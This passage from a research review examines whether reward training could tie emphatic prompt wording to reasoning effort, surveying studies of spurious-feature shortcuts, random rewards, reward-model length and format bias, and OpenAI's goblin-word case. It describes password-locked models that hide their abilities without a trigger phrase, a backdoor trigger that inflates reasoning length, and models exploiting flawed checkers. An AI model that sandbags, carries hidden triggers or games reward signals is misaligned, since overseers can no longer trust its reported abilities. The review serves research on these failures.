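To measure how easily the model could detect a feature, they trained a separate classifier to recognise it from the model's representation of the prompt. They then calculated the feature's *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels together with the classifier. A classifier that quickly becomes accurate needs few bits. The spurious feature, the word "review" in front of a film rating, took about 117 bits, and the target feature, a rating above 6, took about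 207. The ratio of spurious to target was 0.57, and a ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to detect.

When the two features always occurred together in training, the ratio predicted which one the model followed. When a test prompt contained only one of the features, models tended to behave correctly if the target was easy to detect and to follow the spurious feature if the target was hard to detect.

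Next, the researchers added training prompts that had the spurious feature but not the target. For one pair of features, with a ratio of 0.65, these counter-examples had to make up only 1% of the training data before the model earned high reward on prompts with the spurious feature alone. The required share was 5% for the rating pair and 50% in the hardest case. In that case, the spurious feature was a simple prefix, and the target was whether the first 11 tokens contained an even number of spaces, which took 907 bits to describe.

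With so many counter-examples, however, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features, which makes that last result less encouraging. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time, as if the target never occurred. A similar failure with effort would be a model that learns to ignore capitals but also stops working hard on difficult tasks.

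Counter-examples may be less effective at breaking a link between capital letters and effort than they were in the GPT-2 experiment. There, the model lost reward when it followed the spurious feature on the wrong prompt, but a needless check usually doesn't reduce reward.

The results of the tag experiment fall between these cases. Assuming half of all the training prompts carried the answer tags, counter-examples made up 10% of the data at the 80% level, where the shortcut survived, and 15% at the 70% level, where it disappeared. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, rewards and behaviours.

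Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one pair of features at a time. They found similar patterns in a larger version of GPT-2, in a task about toxic text, and in a small model trained on sequences of digits. All these models are tiny by current standards, and none generates reasoning before answering.

Later work has planted shortcuts in the training of models that do reason, where a shortcut can reduce effort. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes GRPO training with either an implicit hint in the data or a flawed checker. Training continued until the model earned more reward than a model trained without the shortcut. By then it had learned to exploit the shortcut and had lost reasoning ability. A cue that leads directly to reward makes work unnecessary, so emphasis would increase effort only if the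 model still had to work to earn the reward.

### Creating a behaviour or amplifying one

If reward training mostly amplifies what a model already does, a cue effect may originate in earlier training. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), Shao, Li and colleagues tested an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

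Random rewards carry no information about which responses are good, so an improvement of that size needs another explanation. The researchers point to the *clip term* in GRPO, which limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. The limit is commonly set at a change of 20% of the token's old probability. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so it never reaches the limit, while a token with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4%. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones.

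According to Shao and colleagues, this bias amplifies habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it, and the share of responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from other developers, often did not improve when trained with random rewards.

If the explanation is right, a cue effect could grow even when the reward has nothing to do with effort. For example, if a model usually double-checks its work on emphatic prompts and usually doesn't on plain ones, a bias towards behavior that is already common could widen the gap between the two rates. This is speculation, because the bias acts on single tokens and nobody has tested it on a habit that depends on the prompt's wording.

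The explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, describes two alternatives. The first is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second alternative is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards and the clipping bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse.

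The random-reward result therefore shows that, in at least one family of models, test scores can rise without the model learning anything about the task from the reward. It is weak evidence for any particular mechanism of amplification. It also makes it risky to test theories of reward training only on Qwen models, and Yang and colleagues used a Qwen model.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of amplification, from a study of how a model begins its own response. Olmo-3-7B, an open model, solved 42% of MATH-500 problems before reward training. When the researchers made every response start with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78%, slightly more than the 75% solved by a reward-trained version. Average response length rose from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. In the researchers' own GRPO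 runs, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Most of the change from reward training was in the first two tokens, after which the models with and without reward training continued in much the same way.

They then traced the effect to data from *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected text. In that data, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". When they replaced the phrase "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data and repeated the training, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy on MATH-500, up from 6% with the original data. "Think step by step" gave 15%. No reward training took place between the edit and the test, so a phrase in the prompt can start to trigger reasoning before reward training begins.

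Length alone did not explain the benefit of the "Okay" opening. Some other openings made responses about twice as long but less accurate than those with no fixed opening. If the effect of emphatic phrasing has a similar origin, the phrasing might trigger a whole style of response from the model's training data, with checks, headings and caveats as well as extra length.

The tag experiment seems to involve both creation and amplification. Reward training produced the needless searches, but any advantage a tag gained from its meaning must have come from earlier training.

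### The simplest rewarded behaviour first

Reward training also tends to pick up easy sources of reward before hard ones. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, rewarded models for three answer formats. The easiest only required a box around the final answer. The next also required answer tags, and the hardest required a separate reasoning section as well. A response in the hardest format satisfied all three, so it would have earned the most reward from the start. The models instead learned the easiest format first, usually within 200 to 300 steps, and moved on to the others afterwards. (The paper's introduction states that they never learned the hardest format, but its results describe them learning it last.)

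The models still adopted the easiest format first when the hardest earned four times as much reward. When a response could satisfy only one format, they settled on the easiest and never adopted the others. The easiest format may also have been the one they already produced most often, so either simplicity or familiarity could explain the order.

"Work harder when there are capitals" is an easier rule to learn than "work harder when the task is hard", which favours the shortcut. But the same study found that models stopped writing out their reasoning when the reward accepted answers with or without it, even where this lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, Gemma-3 12B scored 86.4% under this reward and 94.6% when reasoning was required. A cue could overcome this tendency only if effort on the cued prompts clearly earned more reward.

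### Links made by supervised training

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) came closest to planting emphasis as a cue in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, though they were studying whether developers could uncover abilities that a model was hiding. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. The locked models gave much better answers with it than without it.

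The researchers chose the training responses in advance, pairing every prompt that contained the password with a strong answer and every prompt without it with a weak one, so these models did not discover the correlation by trial and error. In reward training, the model has to produce the higher-effort responses itself, and the link between cue and effort forms only if those responses receive more reward. The study also measured correct answers rather than effort, and the phrase "read it carefully" requests effort as well as adding emphasis.

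The training taught the models to respond to one exact sentence and to ignore others that resembled it, so they probably did not learn to react to emphasis in general. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, and the wrong passwords included "Be careful when reading these questions" and several phrases in capitals. Greenblatt and colleagues found only minor differences when they used other passwords.

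Supervised training can also link a trigger directly to the length of reasoning. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on altered examples so that a trigger in the prompt made their reasoning two to four times as long. A stronger version of the trigger made it three to five times as long, while prompts without the trigger produced about the usual amount. Models can therefore learn to vary their effort in response to a cue, but neither study tests whether reward training would teach them to do so without anyone intending it.

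### The missing experiment

A direct test would combine the planted correlation of Yang and colleagues with emphatic phrasing and a measure of effort. It would use an open model that has not yet been through reward training, and programming or mathematics tasks that a program can check. The researchers would first run this model on every task with short and long reasoning limits. They would classify tasks as needing effort if longer reasoning clearly raises accuracy, and as not needing it if longer reasoning makes no difference, so the classification would not depend on how the prompt is worded.

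They would then train copies of the model on the same tasks and vary only where the cue appears.

| Training run | Cue on tasks that need effort | Cue on other tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned emphasis | 90% | 10% | Tests whether a correlation creates or strengthens the link |
| Random emphasis | 50% | 50% | Shows what reward training does without a correlation |
| Reversed emphasis | 10% | 90% | Tests whether training can overcome the meaning of emphasis |
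| Aligned neutral tag | 90% | 10% | Shows whether the meaning of emphasis adds anything |

The main result would be the cue effect on new tasks that don't need effort, measured in reasoning tokens and in checks. Suppose emphasis adds 150 tokens before training, 200 after the random run and 600 after the aligned run. Then the correlation accounts for 400 tokens, and the rest of the effect does not depend on it. If the neutral tag added only 50 tokens after its aligned run, the meaning of emphasis would matter a great deal. (These numbers are invented.)

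Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds, because testing a single run on more prompts would not measure how much the result varies between runs. If the cue effect had a standard deviation of 200 tokens across runs, five runs of each version would give a standard error of about 126 tokens for the difference between two versions. That would be enough to clearly detect a difference of 400 tokens, but not one of 100.

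Training should last at least hundreds of steps, with regular measurements to show whether an early link fades. A second series could lower the 90% figure towards 50%, since the correlation is probably weaker in real prompts, and a third could add a penalty for length. To test whether raters can create the link, the researchers would replace the automatic check with a reward model trained on judgments from people who saw the emphatic wording. Yang and colleagues trained their models on four H100 processors, so a university laboratory could probably afford at least a small version.

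## What reward signals favour

A program that checks final answers gives no credit for visible work, but raters and reward models might. The length and layout of an answer are easier to see than its accuracy, and a reward model learns from the answers raters choose. For emphasis in prompts to become tied to effort in this way, raters or reward models would also have to favour visible work more when the prompt is emphatic. Researchers have measured the general preference many times, but there is much less evidence on how it depends on the prompt.

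### Length as the main source of reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, gave the first detailed account of length bias. They used PPO to train Llama-7B models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote a deliberately better reply and a deliberately worse one. PPO is an older method related to GRPO, and it also makes high-reward responses more likely.

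During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and rewards rose too. To separate the effect of length from other improvements in reward, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. If training had only made answers longer, the average reward in each bin would have stayed the same, and the overall reward would have risen only because more answers fell into the bins for long answers.

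| Preference data | Total gain in reward | Gain at similar length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers much shorter, the share was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add less reward.

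The researchers then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone, with

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L was a target of 156, 250 or 120 tokens for the three datasets in turn. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and one half as long earns 0.5. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

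The judges' bias towards length does not fully explain this. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained with the learned reward. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Some of the extra length may therefore have helped readers.

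The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at an average of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that in most of the pairs they learned easily, the longer answer was the preferred one. A reward model can thus turn a slight tendency in the judgments into a strong one. The same could happen if raters favoured long answers a little more on emphatic prompts, but these experiments did not vary the prompt's wording.

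### Lists, bold text and emojis

Visible work also includes formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of answers for each formatting pattern, such as bold text, by removing only that pattern from answers that contained it. A judge with no format bias should pick each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Open reward models varied widely. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, favoured bold text in 98% of pairs but was almost neutral on lists, at 50.5%.

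Human preferences were similar but weaker. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, while only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a little data can create such a preference. They removed every example with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured lists in 51% of test pairs. This rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, which made up 0.7% of the dataset. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A language model that already used lists and bold text often used them even more after training on the reward models' choices.

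Emphatic prompts may also be a small part of a developer's data, so this result makes the rater route more plausible. However, the added pairs always favoured the same format, and the answers in each pair differed only in format. Real judgments on emphatic prompts would be much less consistent. The reward model would also have to learn to give length extra weight only when the prompt has capitals, whereas a preference for lists depends on the answer alone. Likewise, a preference for exclamation marks in answers isn't evidence that exclamation marks in prompts affect the reward.

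### Length bias in newer reward models

In the newest measurements, the bias is weaker and sometimes reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, and the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a varied test set for reward models.

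| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal length | Correct answer wins, padded | Reward–length correlation, RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of normal length, but it usually chose the correct answer once that answer was padded. The four newer models penalized padding. Fein and colleagues attribute this to curated training data meant to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty could also come from mistakes introduced by the padding, since a language model wrote the longer versions.

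The last column shows that longer answers still tended to get higher rewards in all five models, but those correlations pool answers to different prompts. If answers to some prompts are both longer and better, pooled rewards will rise with length even if the reward model ignores length among answers to any one prompt. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for training. Fein and colleagues measured it using 64 answers per prompt. Its average absolute value was 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on mathematics, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues had found. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

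Other recent figures also suggest a modest preference for longer answers. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model ranked five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It put the longest answer first in 30.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if length had played no part, and the chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that every reward model analysed favoured the longer candidate on a set of ethical comparisons. Being ten tokens longer multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by roughly two to four. However, adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 0.03, so length did not account for most of the correct choices.

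Some visible effort may even lower the reward. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A model that voices doubt while rechecking its work could therefore lose reward if the reward model sees the recheck. All these measurements concern the visible answer, which is only one part of response effort.

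### A preference that depends on the prompt

To separate a general preference for length from one that depends on the prompt, write the reward for an answer of length ℓ as

r = q + a·c + β·ℓ + γ·c·ℓ.

Here q is the answer's quality, and c is 1 if the prompt is emphatic and 0 otherwise. The number a is a bonus for every answer to an emphatic prompt, β is the general value of length, and γ is the extra value of length on emphatic prompts.

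GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the bonus a cancels out. Preference data cannot reveal such a bonus either, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A positive β favours longer answers under both wordings. Only γ favours extra length specifically on emphatic prompts. (A positive β can still widen a cue effect that the model had before training, since raising effort in general can do this.)

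GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens the effect of γ. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 within a group and varies independently of length. An answer one standard deviation longer than average gains 0.3 in reward on plain prompts and 0.6 on emphatic ones. Its advantage from length is then 0.3/√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.29 on a plain prompt and 0.6/√(1 + 0.6²) ≈ 0.51 on an emphatic one. If all the answers were equally good, the advantage would be 1 in both cases, and doubling the value of length would change nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

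Most studies of length bias estimate something like β, averaged over many prompts. Measuring γ would require scoring the same long and short answers under both wordings. The closest available evidence comes from prompt changes that carry more meaning than capitals do.

The clearest example is from Fein and colleagues, who took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. This shows that wording with no bearing on the right answer can change which answer gets the higher reward. But the added sentence named the answer the user expected, which a cue like "IMPORTANT!!!" does not do.

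The preferred length of an answer can also depend on who is asking. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines artificial preference data for different kinds of users. Preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, but the preferred answers were clearly longer when the user was an AI professor. The paper suggests that this reflects an assumption that professors want detail. A similar assumption about people who write "IMPORTANT" would give a positive γ.

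Reward models also respond to explicit requests, though not reliably. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs answers in different styles with prompts that ask for each style. For one question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop, so a terse answer suits the first and a chatty one the second. Because the task changes with the prompt, a good reward model should change its scores too. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the better reward models, averaged about 70% on the test.

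*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative words, and the pattern reversed when the question was framed negatively. A prompt can therefore change how sharply a reward model distinguishes between answers, as well as which one it ranks first. A γ above zero would be a change of this kind, but one-word replies cannot show whether it applies to length.

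### The creature words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a case in which the company's reward favoured a needless habit under one kind of prompt. Its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen some mentions of these creatures asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and their cause remained unknown until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

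This time, the analysis found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting added instructions before the conversation, called a system prompt, that asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. If the words had come from an internet trend, they would probably have been spread more evenly across users.

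The system prompt could explain some playfulness, but not why the creatures became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

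That figure is a count of datasets, so it does not measure how much mentioning a goblin raised the reward. The outputs could also have differed in other ways, such as tone. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Adding or removing only the creature word, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting, would have isolated its effect.

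OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the words also appeared without it. The company therefore tracked how often they appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose together by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the personality training.

In the toy model, the probability of a rare behaviour is approximately e^(b + w_c·c), where c is now 1 if the Nerdy prompt is present. Raising the general tendency b multiplies the rate by the same factor under both conditions, while raising w_c increases only the rate with the Nerdy prompt. If reward arrived only on Nerdy prompts, b and w_c would rise equally, and the rate would rise faster with the Nerdy prompt than without it. Because the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, most of the change was in something the two conditions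 shared. The reward therefore made creatures more common in general and did little to tie them more tightly to the Nerdy prompt.

Later training could spread the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which a playful style earns reward, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

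OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered out training data that contained them, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after the changes to the reward and data.

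The case is good evidence that a reward tied to one prompt condition can have unintended effects elsewhere in a deployed system. The behaviour's concentration under one prompt, the scores from the reward and the parallel rise during training all point to the reward as the cause. But OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward, outsiders cannot examine the reward or the data, and the company did not measure effort. The case also differs in an important way from the proposed link between emphasis and effort, because the behaviour unexpectedly spread beyond its prompt.

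### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up the creature case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train small models to show a behaviour under one system prompt, then tested them under others. The experiments covered 15 system prompts, two base models and four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and writing shorter reasoning, which is a change in response effort.

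How far a behaviour spread beyond its training prompt varied widely with the prompt. The goblin behaviour appeared under many other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed with its training prompt when it was learned under some others. The researchers measured how much a behaviour stayed with its prompt by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. This gap tended to be larger for prompts that, before training, moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

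Earlier training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt before training it to do so under a specific one, the gap between that prompt and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8. GPT-5.5 may have been in a similar position, since its fine-tuning data already contained creature words.

If the same pattern holds for user messages and for reward training, a few capitals probably wouldn't confine a habit to the prompts that contain them. Capitals presumably change a model's internal state much less than an unusual persona does, so rewarding extra effort on emphatic prompts might mostly raise effort on every prompt. As in the toy model, effort would then depend on the cue only if something held it down on plain prompts.

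## Wording experiments on finished models

No one seems to have yet run experiments on released models that vary only capitals or exclamation marks and measure effort. Researchers have instead tested requests for more work, polite and hostile tones, statements of emotion, and irrelevant text. Requests for more work are the least like surface cues, because a model that works harder after one is following an instruction. Tests of such requests still show how much effort wording can add and whether the added effort improves the result.

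### Requests for more work

Weinberger and Hozez gave 24 small programming tasks to six open models and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 4,644 valid runs. Each task had tests that the agent could run and others that it could not see. The main prompts kept the goal, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word and added a passage after them.

| Added passage | What it asks for | Reasoning tokens, relative to the plain prompt |
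|---|---|---|
| Several approaches | Compare several solutions, then implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Deep thinking | Consider every possibility and keep verifying each step | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Certainty | Recheck the change until nothing can be wrong | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Restatement | Nothing new | About the same, measured as cost |

Of these passages, the restatement is the closest to emphatic phrasing. It repeats the requirements "so nothing is missed" and uses "exactly" four times, but it requests no extra work. It had no effect, which suggests that the other passages raised effort through what they requested and not through their length or insistence. However, the restatement contains no capitals or urgency, so it is only a mild test of emphasis.

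Weinberger and Hozez examined success rates most closely for the prompt that asked for several approaches. Agents solved 95.2% of tasks with this request and 96.5% without it. In the matched comparisons where results differed, agents did better with the plain prompt in 26 and with the request in 13. An early analysis suggested that the request improved success on hard tasks by 4.8 percentage points. But a task can look hard because a few runs failed by chance, and results on such a task tend to improve under any prompt. The gain fell to 0.4 points when the researchers checked it on runs they had not used to label the hard tasks.

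However, the plain prompt already had a 96.5% success rate on these tasks, so no wording could add more than 3.5 points, and the experiment could not reliably detect gains below about 2.8 points. In a separate experiment on harder software tasks, a higher effort setting helped some models on some tasks and only added cost in other cases. The prompt results therefore show that extra reasoning was wasteful on small, well-specified tasks, but not that it is wasteful in general.

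The certainty passage also led the agents to make about 1.75 more tool calls after the visible tests had passed. In one run, an agent repeated an already successful test suite six times. This is a poor use of computation, but the passage included the instruction to "re-verify the change repeatedly".

The software around the model mattered more than the wording. With the same models, tasks and prompts, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as a simpler agent program, at similar success rates. The savings from lowering the effort setting also depended on the software. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same rule for lowering it saved about 19% in Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek's agent program, which requested heavy reasoning by default. A cue effect measured in one program may therefore be much larger or smaller in another.

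Weinberger and Hozez work for the company PointFive, and their paper proposes an automatic controller to reduce this kind of waste, so they have some interest in finding it. But they fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the results and published their prompts, code and raw records, which makes selective reporting harder.

An even stronger request had a smaller relative effect on difficult mathematics. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) compared a standard prompt with the maximum-effort prompt that DeepSeek wrote for its V4 model, using 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The DeepSeek prompt combines a request with emphasis. It demands an "absolute maximum" of effort, puts "MUST" in capitals, and tells the model to test its logic against every edge case.

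| Model | Reasoning tokens, standard | Reasoning tokens, maximum effort | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 28,755 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 10,624 | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 27,525 | 73.8% | 73.9% |

The paper summarises the increase as 10–15%, which fits Gemma and gpt-oss but not Qwen, whose reasoning did not get longer. The largest gain in accuracy is about four problems out of 400, and selection could partly explain it, since the researchers tried several wordings and reported the one that performed best. The models may also have had little room to increase their effort, because they were already writing thousands of tokens per problem and gpt-oss was running at a very high effort setting.

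A small test on easy problems produced much larger percentage increases in tokens. *Think harder*, a blog post by the software vendor Raindrop, tested three short counting and probability problems with and without an instruction to think hard and check the work carefully. The instruction raised Claude Opus 5's total tokens at low effort from 424 to 704, more than the 662 it used at high effort without the instruction. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning tokens at low effort from 60 to 114, about the same as its 113 at high effort.

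The instruction also had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, producing more total tokens in 23 of 26 combinations of model and effort setting. A test of emphasis would therefore need to keep the instruction's position fixed as well as its wording.

Only 12 of the 280 tokens that Opus added counted as reasoning. Raindrop attributes this to Opus writing some of its extra reasoning into the visible answer. The post doesn't report accuracy, and three problems are too few to say much about other tasks. The percentages exaggerate the contrast with *Reasoning Shift*, because the 66% increase for Opus was 280 tokens, while the 14% increase for gpt-oss was 3,345.

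### Tone mixed with requests

Politeness and rudeness look more like surface cues, because neither specifies how much work to do. But the sentences researchers use to convey a tone often include an instruction too. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) measured effort and accuracy for seven tones. They wrote one fixed prefix of 18 to 25 words for each tone and put it before each of 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Under every tone, they also gave the models a separate instruction to show their reasoning step by step.

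The table shows the average number of output tokens over ten runs. The second column lists what each prefix says about the length, care or speed of the answer.

| Tone | Request in the prefix | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | None | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | None | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | Evaluate the question carefully | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
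| Neutral | Give a single letter | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | No extra text, answer immediately | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | Answer right now, no commentary | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Answer instantly | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

The paper's headline result is that output length varied by up to 44.3%, a figure that comes from Flash Lite alone. That model's average output was longest with the polite prefix (2,195 tokens) and shortest with the neutral one (1,222 tokens). The difference is 44.3% of the longer average, so Flash Lite produced about 80% more tokens with the polite prefix than with the neutral one. Calculated the same way, the ranges for the other three models were 13.1%, 23.0% and 23.2%.

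Tone may have little to do with the 44.3%. The polite prefix asks the model to evaluate the question carefully, while the neutral prefix asks for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", so a model that writes less after the neutral prefix is doing what the user asked. All four models wrote less with the neutral prefix than with the very polite one, by 6% to 38%.

Only the sycophantic and very polite prefixes contain no request about effort. The first calls the model a "flawless, brilliant system", and the second expresses hope that its day is going well. The difference in output between them was less than 4% on every model. Both are friendly, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of hostility, but it suggests that changing the tone has a small effect when the requests stay the same.

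Threats are more relevant here because they raise the stakes. The threatening prefix combines a warning that a wrong answer will get the model's environment wiped with a demand for an instant answer, so the two parts could push effort in opposite directions. Kumar told Fortune that "rude, threatening language expressing urgency elicits shorter responses" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, November 2026). But in his results, the threat produced longer answers than the neutral prefix on three of the four models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it produced the longest answers of all seven tones.

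Accuracy varied much less than length, by at most 3 percentage points on any model. On Flash Lite, the neutral prefix led to the fewest tokens and the highest accuracy, at 88.2%, compared with 87.7% for the polite prefix. The polite prefix's additional 973 tokens per question evidently did not help on average. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rude prefix led to the fewest tokens and the lowest accuracy, so some of the missing tokens may have been useful.

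To explain the difference in accuracy, Kumar and Dobariya examined 25 questions that Flash Lite answered correctly with the neutral prefix and incorrectly with the rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On one physics question, it wrote 435 tokens with the rude prefix and got the answer wrong, then wrote 10,358 with the neutral prefix and got it right. These cases can mislead, because on average Flash Lite wrote 35% more with the rude prefix. The researchers also examined only questions on which the neutral prefix did better. Its overall lead was 17 questions, so the rude prefix must have done better on about eight.

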